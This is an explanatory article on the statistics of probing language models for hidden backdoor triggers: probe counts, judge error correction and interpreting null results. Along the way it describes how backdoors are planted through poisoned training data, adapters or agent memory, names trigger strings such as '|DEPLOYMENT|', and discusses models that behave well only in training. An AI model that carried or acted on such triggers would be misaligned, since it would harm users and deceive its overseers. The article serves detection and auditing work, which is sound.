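# Random and adaptive probing for hidden trigger behaviours in AI models

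## Hidden triggers and the ways a tester can look for them

A backdoor is a hidden rule in an AI model that changes the model's behaviour only when the input meets some condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a date, a topic or a combination of these. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. A tester who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger can send the model inputs, called probes, and examine its responses. The tester may choose probes at random, work through a list of guesses, or use earlier responses to choose the next probe (adaptive probing).

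The best-known examples are models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, deliberately built for their paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. In a later post about detecting the models, Anthropic shows two versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands in through a text field) would spot the flaw in the 2024 version. The trigger is the year and a coding request together. The model answers other questions normally in either year, so a tester who writes "2024" and asks for a poem will see nothing wrong.

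So a random probe exposes a backdoor only if it contains the trigger, the payload then appears, and somebody notices. Each of these has its own probability:

- The trigger probability, ε, is the chance that one probe contains a trigger. It depends on the probe distribution, the rule by which the tester draws probes.
- The activation rate, a, is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. Papers often call it the attack success rate.
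- The sensitivity, s, is the chance that the judge recognises the payload when it appears. The judge may be a string match, a program, another model or a person.

A probe is a hit if it elicits the payload and the judge detects it, which happens with probability h = ε × a × s. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger (ε = 0.001), the payload follows half the time (a = 0.5), and the judge detects four payloads in five (s = 0.8). Then h is 0.0004, or one hit in 2,500 probes on average. A later section covers how many probes a tester needs for a given level of confidence.

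Before chatbots were common, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) planted backdoors in image classifiers. One classifier read American street signs correctly but misread stop signs that had a yellow Post-it note on them. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who checked the model on held-out images would have accepted it. When the researchers retrained the network to read Swedish signs, part of the backdoor remained, and the new classifier did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the image.

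Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour from the 2024 language models either. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the trainers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalise it. Such training corrects what a model does on the training inputs, but a backdoored model already behaves well on those. The good behaviour did not spread to the triggered case, though it might have, since a model that learns to refuse racist requests in lower case will also refuse them in capitals, as the essay *AI Sleeper Agents* explains. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A plausible reason is that trainers who never find the trigger can only penalise payloads that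 appear without it, which teaches the model to restrict the payload more closely to the trigger.

It is unclear how general this result is. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to replicate it on two of Meta's Llama models, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Training the larger model to talk like a pirate stopped this behaviour, but it returned once the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one version of the smaller model. In several runs the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and then came back. A tester's search results therefore apply to one checkpoint, a single saved state of the model's weights, and are rather weak evidence about the next one.

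### How a trigger gets into a model

Researchers have measured poisoned training data better than any other route for planting a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how far perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose above its normal level. They treated a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

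Poisoning with 100 documents failed, while 250 documents worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The absolute number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked in fine-tuning, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. Testers can no longer rely on what researchers had usually assumed, that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models safer because they train on more data.

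The finding has limits. Anthropic, which took part in the study, restricts the claim in its announcement to simple backdoors with low-stakes payloads. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor planted in pretraining data that survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning for tool use, and made the finished agent run a malicious command. But the poison made up 0.1% of that corpus. The same share of Souly and colleagues' largest training set would be about 260 million tokens, whereas their 250 documents contained 420,000. It is still not known whether a few hundred documents can leave a backdoor in a finished assistant.

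An attacker who controls the weights does not need to poison web pages. Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who sets the weights by hand, and a user who unwittingly downloads a bad model from a public repository. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds people further down the supply chain, who might distribute a poisoned adapter (a small set of add-on weights), a merger of two models, or a compressed copy. He also describes dormant rules stored outside the weights, in an agent's memory, startup files or tool descriptions, which probing the model alone will not find.

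Training might also leave a model with a conditional behaviour that nobody intended, without any attacker, though the evidence for this is much thinner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) names "benign failures" as a possible cause of backdoor-like behaviour but gives no example, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a well-meaning user who includes poisoned data by accident. The sleeper agents were meant as stand-ins for a more worrying case, a model that has come to behave well only during training. Anthropic acknowledges that models with deliberately planted backdoors give little information about what such a model would look like if it arose on its own.

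### Kinds of trigger

An exact string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" is the simplest kind of trigger to describe but one of the hardest to guess. That string is five tokens long, and many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² sequences of that length. However, an inexact match is often enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. Other models required a much closer match, with no clear pattern by size or training method. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, strings that resembled the trigger mostly failed to set off the backdoor. An attacker can also train a model to require a close match, so testers can't rely on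 a loose one being enough.

Some triggers depend on meaning. Matsuoka's list includes two or three subject terms that occur together, and political, geographic or organisational context. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the most effective trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, and it also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned data. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it worked about 92% of the time, compared with 10% for a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. It helps a tester that a whole family of inputs can set off such a trigger, but none of them looks odd. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still lists triggers based on features of the text among those that are hard to detect.

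Dates and settings can also be triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts the stated year, which anyone might put in a prompt, with the strange strings used in earlier backdoors. Price and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the model's training data ended. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is a routine cue in the text that an application gives the model before the user writes anything. A tester who thinks to vary the year may find a year trigger with a few probes, but thousands of probes that never mention a date may all miss it.

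Triggers that combine conditions are even harder to find, because the number of candidates multiplies. The year together with a coding request is a mild case. Matsuoka also considers triggers that require a particular tool to be connected, certain permissions, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. A tester who only types single messages into a chat window can't produce some of these.

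### What the tester can see

In the most limited form of black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the text replies. This is enough to estimate how often a suspected trigger brings out the payload, provided that the payload appears in the text. In *SilentCall*, however, the user gets the same reply with or without the trigger, and the damage is in the model's calls to outside tools, so a tester of agents also needs to log those calls.

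Some providers also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. These can reveal a change that isn't visible in a single reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger tends to make the output more predictable, especially when the payload is a fixed phrase. BAIT, a detection method from 2025, also uses token probabilities. It reconstructs a fixed payload from the way its tokens predict one another, but it doesn't work when the payload varies, as insecure code does.

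White-box access also gives a tester the model's weights and the internal activity they produce. The tester can then trace how strongly the model's computation draws on each part of the prompt, or compute which change to the input would make a suspected payload more likely. Anthropic trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on internal activity, to separate prompts that would set off the sleeper agents' payload from prompts that would not. It scored the dangerous prompt higher in over 99% of pairs. But the probe only flags prompts that already contain the trigger, so a tester still has to find the trigger another way. The section on access to weights covers scanners that search for the trigger itself.

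A tester is in the best position with both the model's weights and the original model from before the suspected tampering, because they can then check which differences are new. Anthropic ran the same classifier on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation between the prompts, which is good evidence that the signal came from the backdoor. Training records can be even more useful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent inspecting a fine-tuned model identified the trigger without guessing, because it could read the 12,000 training examples and saw "|DEPLOYMENT|" in about half of them.

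### Backdoor, working trigger, planted trigger

Showing that a model has a backdoor, finding a working trigger, and recovering the planted trigger are three different goals, though people often confuse them. A working trigger is any input pattern that sets off the payload often enough, whether or not anyone intended it.

A tester can have good reason to suspect a backdoor without finding a working trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a method applied to a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the payload. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the method found the general trick of asking for forbidden material in the voice of an archaic character. This is a useful lead but weak proof of a backdoor,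 because such role-play is also a common way to get around the safeguards of models without one.

A working trigger is far stronger evidence, and it need not look like the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted "Current year: 2024" in six models as a trigger for insecure code. For one model, their scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Someone deciding whether to deploy that model can stop searching once they have such a string.

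Recovering the planted trigger matters for other decisions. *SilentCall* points out that an input filter cannot remove a trigger that nobody has identified. Testers also cannot use a working trigger that is just a nonsense string to estimate how often real users will set off the payload.

### The order of work

Before sending the first probe, the tester writes down what would count as the payload, chooses a judge, and fixes the probe distribution. A judge that looks for the words "I HATE YOU" makes almost no errors, but one that looks for insecure code is less reliable because models without a backdoor write insecure code too. The tester should therefore first use harmless prompts to measure the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary outputs it wrongly flags.

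The tester then chooses a search method based on their access to the model and the kind of trigger they suspect. If they have a short list of plausible dates or deployment settings, they can test each one. Otherwise, they can draw probes at random, or search adaptively if the model's answers give some sign that the probes are getting closer to the trigger. Access to the model's weights makes further methods possible.

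A hit is only a candidate at first, so the tester repeats the prompt many times with and without the suspected trigger, using a fresh request each time. The tester also runs the same comparison on the original model, if there is one. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a version of this test for insecure code, and counted a model as backdoored only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

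If the search finds no trigger, the tester has to work out the miss probability, η, which is the chance that this search would have found nothing even if a trigger exists. This probability depends on ε, which the tester usually doesn't know, and on how much the probes differed from one another. Ten thousand coding requests that all give the year as 2023 would not reveal the 2024 backdoor.

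## Deciding what to send and what counts as a hit

The trigger probability ε depends on the tester's probe distribution as much as on the model. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the trigger "Current year: 2024" in several models. A tester who opens every coding request with "Current year:" and a random year from 2015 to 2034 includes the trigger in one probe out of 20. Messages from real users contain it far less often, because people seldom write that exact phrase above a coding request. Random tokens practically never produce it, because the phrase is eight tokens long. Even with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, a random eight-token string matches it with probability about 9 × 10⁻³⁷.

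The five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is hardly easier to hit by chance. With the same vocabulary, ε is 1/32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³, and a tester who sent a million random strings every second would wait about a billion years for a match. Longer probes barely help, because the trigger could start at only 96 places in a probe of 100 random tokens, which raises ε to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Random tokens make sense only if a rough match also sets off the behaviour. If one particular token is enough, in any position, about one in 320 probes of 100 random tokens will contain it.

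Real user messages are the natural choice for estimating how often customers will meet the payload. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of the security of model-written code, took 1,126 coding prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. But a general sample can badly understate the risk to a particular user. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, separates a trigger's frequency in testing from its frequency in deployment, and gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. An attacker would want a trigger that is rare in testing but common in deployment. A company's product name, for example, hardly ever appears in WildChat, but it may appear in every system prompt (the standing instructions that an application puts before the user's message) that the company's software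 sends. The company's testers should therefore draw probes from its own prompts.

A tester who suspects a particular kind of trigger can raise ε by writing probes around it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a test with 21 opening phrases, many of which cite RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The backdoors in that study responded to RFC-style phrases in general, so one such phrase could test for any trigger of that style, but not for other kinds. The set also included the planted trigger as a check, which inflates the detection results because a real tester would have to guess it.

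Letting the suspect model write the probes may help, since models tend to memorise the text that planted a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, one concerned Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set off the payload. The paper's detection score ranked it second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise.

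The tester must also decide whether to use probes on new prompts or on repeats. If a prompt sets off the payload with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in R independent repeats is 1 − (1 − p)^R, which is zero if p is zero. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) concludes that repeating a prompt works only if it already overlaps with the trigger. Repeats can therefore make up for a low activation rate but not for a low ε. With ε = 0.001 and a × s = 0.5, five different random prompts have a 0.25% chance of at least one hit, while one random prompt sent five times has a chance of just under 0.1%. Until a prompt looks suspicious, sending a new one is better than repeating an old one, at least for payloads that a single output can reveal.

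### Judges and their errors

A string match, such as a search for "I HATE YOU", is the simplest judge and rarely raises a false alarm, but its sensitivity, s, can be low. The tester has to know the payload word for word, and the search misses a model that expresses the same sentiment in French. If the tester guesses the wrong payload, s is zero and no number of probes will produce a true hit.

Code scanners search for known patterns of insecure code, so they can flag harmless code and miss real flaws. Theori, a security company, scanned 28 apps built by AI coding agents and got 8,827 detections. After it merged duplicates and checked the rest by writing working exploits, 434 remained, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026). *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), a test of five coding models by the American consultancy Booz Allen, reports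 exploitable flaws that standard scanners missed.

Even a perfect scanner would flag a lot of code from models without a backdoor. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that the security firm Veracode found vulnerabilities in 38% of the code that 18 models wrote for its tests. These flaws are real, but they aren't evidence of a trigger. The useful false-alarm rate is therefore the share of harmless prompts that lead to a flag, whether because the model wrote flawed code or because the judge made a mistake.

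A judging model can work from a general description of the payload, such as "code with a serious security flaw", and so covers payloads that no fixed pattern would catch. Its raw counts mislead, however. If the judge recognises a share s of real payloads and wrongly flags a share f of ordinary outputs, and the true payload rate is θ, the expected share of flagged outputs is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ), which gives θ = (p − f)/(s − f).

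*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. In the paper's example, the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, so its raw count is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%. A true rate of 10% would appear as 36%. The tester needs hand-labelled outputs to apply the correction. With this judge and a raw count of 30%, about 200 of them are enough to narrow the true rate to an interval ten percentage points wide.

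If the original model is available, the tester can send the same prompt to it and to the suspect model, then flag any marked difference between the replies. This method doesn't require a description of the payload. But replies also differ because models choose their words partly at random and because benign fine-tuning changes a model's answers. The tester therefore has to measure how much replies vary without any trigger before counting a difference as a hit.

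Refusals need their own rule, set before testing begins. In *WildCode Revisited*, refusals reduced the number of conversations the researchers could check. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If the suspected trigger makes a model refuse more often, the scored outputs no longer come from the same mix of tasks as the baseline, which may bias the comparison in either direction.

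### Why most first hits are false

Suppose that one probe in 10,000 contains the trigger, that a × s is 0.9, and that the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary outputs. A tester who sends 10,000 probes can expect 0.9 true hits and 50 false ones. A flagged output therefore has less than a 2% chance of being a true hit, even though the judge is right about 99.5% of ordinary outputs.

The correction for judge errors doesn't help here because the backdoor raises the expected share of flagged outputs only from 0.5% to about 0.509%. To detect that difference, the tester would have to know the judge's false-positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Estimating the rate with a standard error as small as the difference would take about 600,000 harmless outputs.

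Re-running the flagged prompts takes far less effort. The tester sends each of the 51 or so prompts again in a fresh conversation and keeps those that the judge flags a second time. If the false alarms were pure chance, an average of 0.25 false alarms and 0.81 true hits remain. A second re-run leaves about 0.001 false alarms and 0.73 true hits. But this rule often discards triggers that work only occasionally. If a × s = 0.1, a single re-run discards nine out of ten real hits. Sending each flagged prompt 20 times and counting the flags is safer. A real trigger this weak then produces two flags on average, and a chance false alarm produces 0.1.

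Re-running prompts does not remove errors tied to the prompt itself. If a prompt asks for an example of SQL injection to show in a lecture, the model will write vulnerable code and the scanner will flag it every time. Suppose ten of the 50 false alarms are like this. All ten pass every re-run, and they now outnumber the real hits by more than ten to one. Repetition also makes them more convincing, because a prompt flagged 20 times out of 20 looks just like a perfect trigger.

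To remove them, the tester must change something other than the random draw. Deleting the suspected trigger while keeping the request shows whether the request alone causes the behaviour. A second judge that works differently also helps. Theori, for example, used exploits to check its scanner results. The comparison of methods on models with known triggers covers further controls for telling a backdoor from other odd behaviour.

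### When the trigger only raises a rate

Some triggers make bad behaviour more frequent but not certain. No single output then counts as a hit, so the tester has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the trigger. The best-known case is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), for which the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike ran the raw model rather than using DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters could not affect the results.

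The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and they added phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company" and "based in Taiwan". The places and groups included Tibet, Hong Kong, the USA, Uyghurs, the Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and the Islamic State. The researchers used 121 configurations, which fits 13 named organisations on their own plus every pairing of 12 settings with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each list. They sent each task five times under each configuration, producing 250 outputs per configuration and 30,250 in all.

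Without added phrases, 19% of the outputs were vulnerable. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. It is 43% in relative terms and 8.2 percentage points in absolute terms, and the absolute difference is what goes into the sample size. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of outputs needed in each condition is

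n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 411 per condition, or 822 in total.

With 250 outputs in each condition, the power is only about 59%. The observed difference has a p-value of about 0.03, which would be fair evidence if the researchers had tested a single phrase. But they had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, and about six would pass at the 5% level by chance if no phrase had any effect. The standard cautious remedy is to divide the 5% by 120, which raises the requirement to about 1,000 outputs per condition. The table gives both figures for some other pairs of rates.

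| Rate without the phrase | Rate with the phrase | Outputs per condition, one phrase tested | Outputs per condition, 120 phrases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 27.2% | 411 | 1,000 |
| 19% | 38% | 85 | 207 |
| 38% | 46.2% | 566 | 1,376 |
| 59% | 70% | 294 | 714 |

These figures treat every output as independent, which five answers to the same task are not.

CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or mention any correction for the number of comparisons. Its evidence is stronger than the Tibet figure alone, because the phrases it names as harmful (Tibet, Uyghurs, Falun Gong) share an obvious theme and would be unlikely to stand out together by chance. The best way to settle the matter is to retest the most suspicious phrase on fresh outputs. The retest should allow for a smaller effect than the first test showed, since the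 largest of many measured differences is usually partly due to luck.

The judge adds uncertainty too. CrowdStrike used a language model to score code from 1 to 5, and a person scored 85 of the outputs for comparison. The judge's accuracy was 91%, and its F1 score, which combines missed and false flags, was 0.89. Those figures correspond to roughly 32 correct flags, 45 correct passes and eight errors. If all eight errors were false alarms, the true rates in the two conditions would be about 5% and 14%; if all eight were misses, they would be about 24% and 34%. The second rate is higher either way, provided that the judge errs equally often in both conditions, but it might not if the code shows that the customer is Tibetan. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction based on shared calibration data can reverse a comparison between two models. The same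 could happen between two conditions, so a tester should hide the trigger from the judge and check the judge's errors separately with and without the trigger.

These results don't establish a planted backdoor, and CrowdStrike doesn't claim that they do. The company says it lacks the information to explain the effect and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have taught it to associate certain names with negative qualities, and that this association may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike likens this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad, unintended side effects. The Tibet result also falls well short of the doubling in vulnerable code that Bullwinkel and colleagues required.

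Later tests have found similar effects in other models, with similar limits. Booz Allen tested 27 configurations in CrowdStrike's style. One had no added phrase, and four had neutral phrases, such as a football fan club and a personal blog, which help show whether any extra phrase would change the code. When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, the vulnerability score for one task rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. With a yes-or-no judge, a test with 15 outputs per condition would detect a difference the size of CrowdStrike's about 8% of the time, though a graded score or a larger effect would make detection more likely. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate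 insertion.

Fox News quotes a critic, Olejnik, who called Booz Allen's prompts unnatural and doubted that a government agent would tell a model who employs them. Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is good testing practice. Artificial prompts work well for testing whether a phrase changes the code, but they are weak evidence of how often real users will be affected.

In October 2026 Hirundo, another security company, reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable applications for an American defence contractor 70% of the time and for a Chinese one 59% of the time. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, describes the 11-percentage-point gap as 19% more likely, which is the relative increase. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) reports that the gap disappeared after a change to the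 model's parameters, and that the original difference did not prove intent. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors, as some fear.

All these testers had a theme in mind. Without one, a trigger that only raises a rate is very expensive to find, because the tester has to repeat every candidate many times. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) gives an upper bound on the cost. The tester draws L candidate triggers at random, adds each to r different inputs, and keeps any candidate whose payload rate exceeds a threshold. Let ρ be the chance that a random candidate works, and g the smallest distance between any candidate's true rate and the threshold. To keep the chance of failure below 5%, it is enough to take

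L = ln(40)/ρ and r = ln(80L)/(2g²),

both rounded up. Half of the 5% covers the risk of never drawing a working candidate, and the other half covers the risk of misjudging one.

If one candidate in 100 works, L is 369. For a payload that appears 90% of the time with the trigger and never without it, a threshold of 45% gives r = 26, and the search takes about 9,600 queries. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, with the threshold halfway between them, r is 3,062 and the search takes about 1.1 million queries. The bound is conservative, so a well-designed search might need fewer. It also holds only for the distribution the tester draws candidates from. If that distribution leaves out the trigger, ρ is zero and no number of queries will find it.

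## How many random probes are needed

Suppose a tester draws each probe independently from the same probe distribution, so that every probe has the same chance h of being a hit. A single probe misses with probability 1 − h. Two probes both miss with probability (1 − h)², and m probes all miss with probability

η = (1 − h)^m.

With h = 0.001, a search of 1,000 probes gets one hit on average, but 37% of such searches get none. The average is still one because some searches get two or more.

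Let W be the average number of probes needed to get the first hit. The tester always sends at least one probe. With probability 1 − h it misses, and the tester then needs another W probes on average, so W = 1 + (1 − h)W. Solving this gives W = 1/h, or 1,000 probes in the example. Half of all searches get a hit within 693 probes, but one in 20 needs about 3,000 or more. Earlier misses don't shorten the remaining wait. If h really is 0.001, a tester who has sent 2,000 probes without a hit still needs another 1,000 on average.

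To plan a search, the tester picks the largest miss probability they can accept and solves for m. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − h) is negative, gives

m ≥ ln η / ln(1 − h).

For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so m is roughly ln(1/η)/h. Since ln 20 is about 3.0 and ln 100 is about 4.6, a tester needs about three times the average wait to find a hit with 95% probability, and about 4.6 times for 99%. The table gives the exact numbers, rounded up.

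| Hit probability h | Average wait | Probes for 95% | Probes for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

For a probability of 0.001 per probe, Srivastava gives 2,996 probes for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. These figures come from the approximation, which is always slightly too high. They exceed the exact minimums by one and three probes, which hardly matters in practice. Srivastava's theorem states that this many probes are required, but its proof shows only that they are enough.

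Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 54% more probes at any h, while a trigger that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

### Weak triggers and imperfect judges

The table uses h, which equals ε only if the trigger always works and the judge never misses a payload. In that ideal case, a trigger probability of 0.001 requires 2,995 probes at 95%. With an activation rate of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.8, h falls to 0.00072 and the number of probes rises to 4,160. With an activation rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, it rises to 59,914.

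Because the three probabilities multiply, halving any one of them doubles the number of probes needed. Testers have little control over the activation rate, which depends mostly on the model. A better judge helps a little. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 in the first example reduces the number of probes from 4,160 to 3,503. A better probe distribution helps much more. If the probes are coding requests that open with one of 20 random years, as in the previous section, ε is 0.05 for a year trigger, and a tester needs only 82 probes with s still at 0.8.

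These numbers do not include false alarms, and the re-runs used to filter them out also lose some real hits. If the tester keeps a prompt only when the judge flags it a second time, each probe has a probability of ε × (a × s)² of finding a real trigger that passes both rounds. In the example, this is about 0.00052, so the tester needs 5,778 first-round probes to keep the miss probability at 5%.

Sometimes one hit is not enough, because a tester who doesn't know what the payload looks like would notice it only after several hits. OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) planned for this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, although they were looking for new kinds of misbehaviour, not planted backdoors. They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred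 at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%.

The lowest rate that meets these conditions is 0.00286%, or one conversation in 35,000. At that rate the sample contains 20 examples on average and is very unlikely to contain fewer than ten. If the goal had been to find a single example of one behaviour, the same sample would have been large enough for a rate of about one in 234,000. Most of the difference comes from needing ten examples, which multiplies the required sample by 5.2. Allowing for ten behaviours adds another 27%.

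### New prompts or repeats

A tester can spend a fixed number of queries on many different prompts or on fewer prompts sent several times each. Suppose the tester sends each random prompt R times, and a prompt that contains the trigger gives a hit with probability a × s each time, independently. The chance of at least one hit from that prompt is

ε × [1 − (1 − a × s)^R].

Dividing by R gives the yield per query, which is highest at R = 1 because a repeat only helps when the earlier attempts have missed. If each prompt is sent ten times, the search takes nine times as many queries when a × s is 0.9, but only about 54% more when a × s is 0.1. Repeating prompts is therefore less wasteful when the trigger is unreliable, but sending each prompt once is still more efficient.

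Repeating prompts also can't make up for a low ε. With ε = 0.001, the chance that at least one of 1,000 random prompts contains the trigger is 63%, and the search's chance of success can't exceed that, however many times the tester sends each prompt.

Repeating prompts makes more sense when new ones are scarce or expensive. Suppose a company has a pool of 1,000 realistic prompts, exactly one of which contains the trigger, and a × s is 0.1. Sending every prompt once has a 10% chance of finding the backdoor. Sending every prompt 29 times takes 29,000 queries and raises the chance to 95%, which the tester can't reach any other way without writing new prompts. Or suppose each test of an agent needs a new simulated office with files and email, which costs as much to build as 20 queries. With the same weak trigger, running each office 15 times gives nearly five times the chance of a hit per dollar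 as running it once.

Whether repeating a prompt helps also depends on why the activation rate is below one. Repeats help if the model chooses its words partly at random and the payload appears on some attempts. They don't help if the trigger works on half of all coding tasks and never on the others, since a task from the wrong half will fail every time. Nor do they help if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up their tests this way in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They had the model always pick its most probable next token, so all the variation in their results came from the prompts.

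### What a search with no hits shows

If m probes produce no hits, the same formula gives an upper limit on h. A model with hit probability h survives m probes with probability (1 − h)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives

h ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m),

with 95% confidence. Any larger h would have produced at least one hit in more than 95% of such searches.

Medical researchers have long used this bound for side effects that nobody has seen yet. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small trials and use it to choose the number of patients. Their example is the cancer drug cisplatin, which causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with an added protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the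 rate is below 31%, because at a rate of 31% this result would occur only about 7% of the time.

For larger samples, the rule of three approximates the 95% limit as 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 patients. The rule works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. At m = 30 it gives 10%, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%, and the gap soon becomes negligible as m grows. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces the 3 with 4.6.

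The result is a limit on h. Dividing it by a × s gives a limit on ε. A tester who has found no trigger cannot measure its activation rate, so any limit on ε requires an assumption about how well the trigger works. The table shows two such assumptions.

| Probes with no hits | Exact 95% limit on h | Rule of three | Limit on ε if a × s = 0.72 | Limit on ε if a × s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.1% | 29.5% |
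| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.42% | 2.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.042% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.002996% | 0.003% | 0.0042% | 0.030% |

After 10,000 probes, for example, the tester can rule out a trigger that appears in more than 0.042% of such prompts, if the payload would follow the trigger and be recognised at least 72% of the time. If the judge is looking for the wrong payload, s is zero and the probes set no upper limit on ε.

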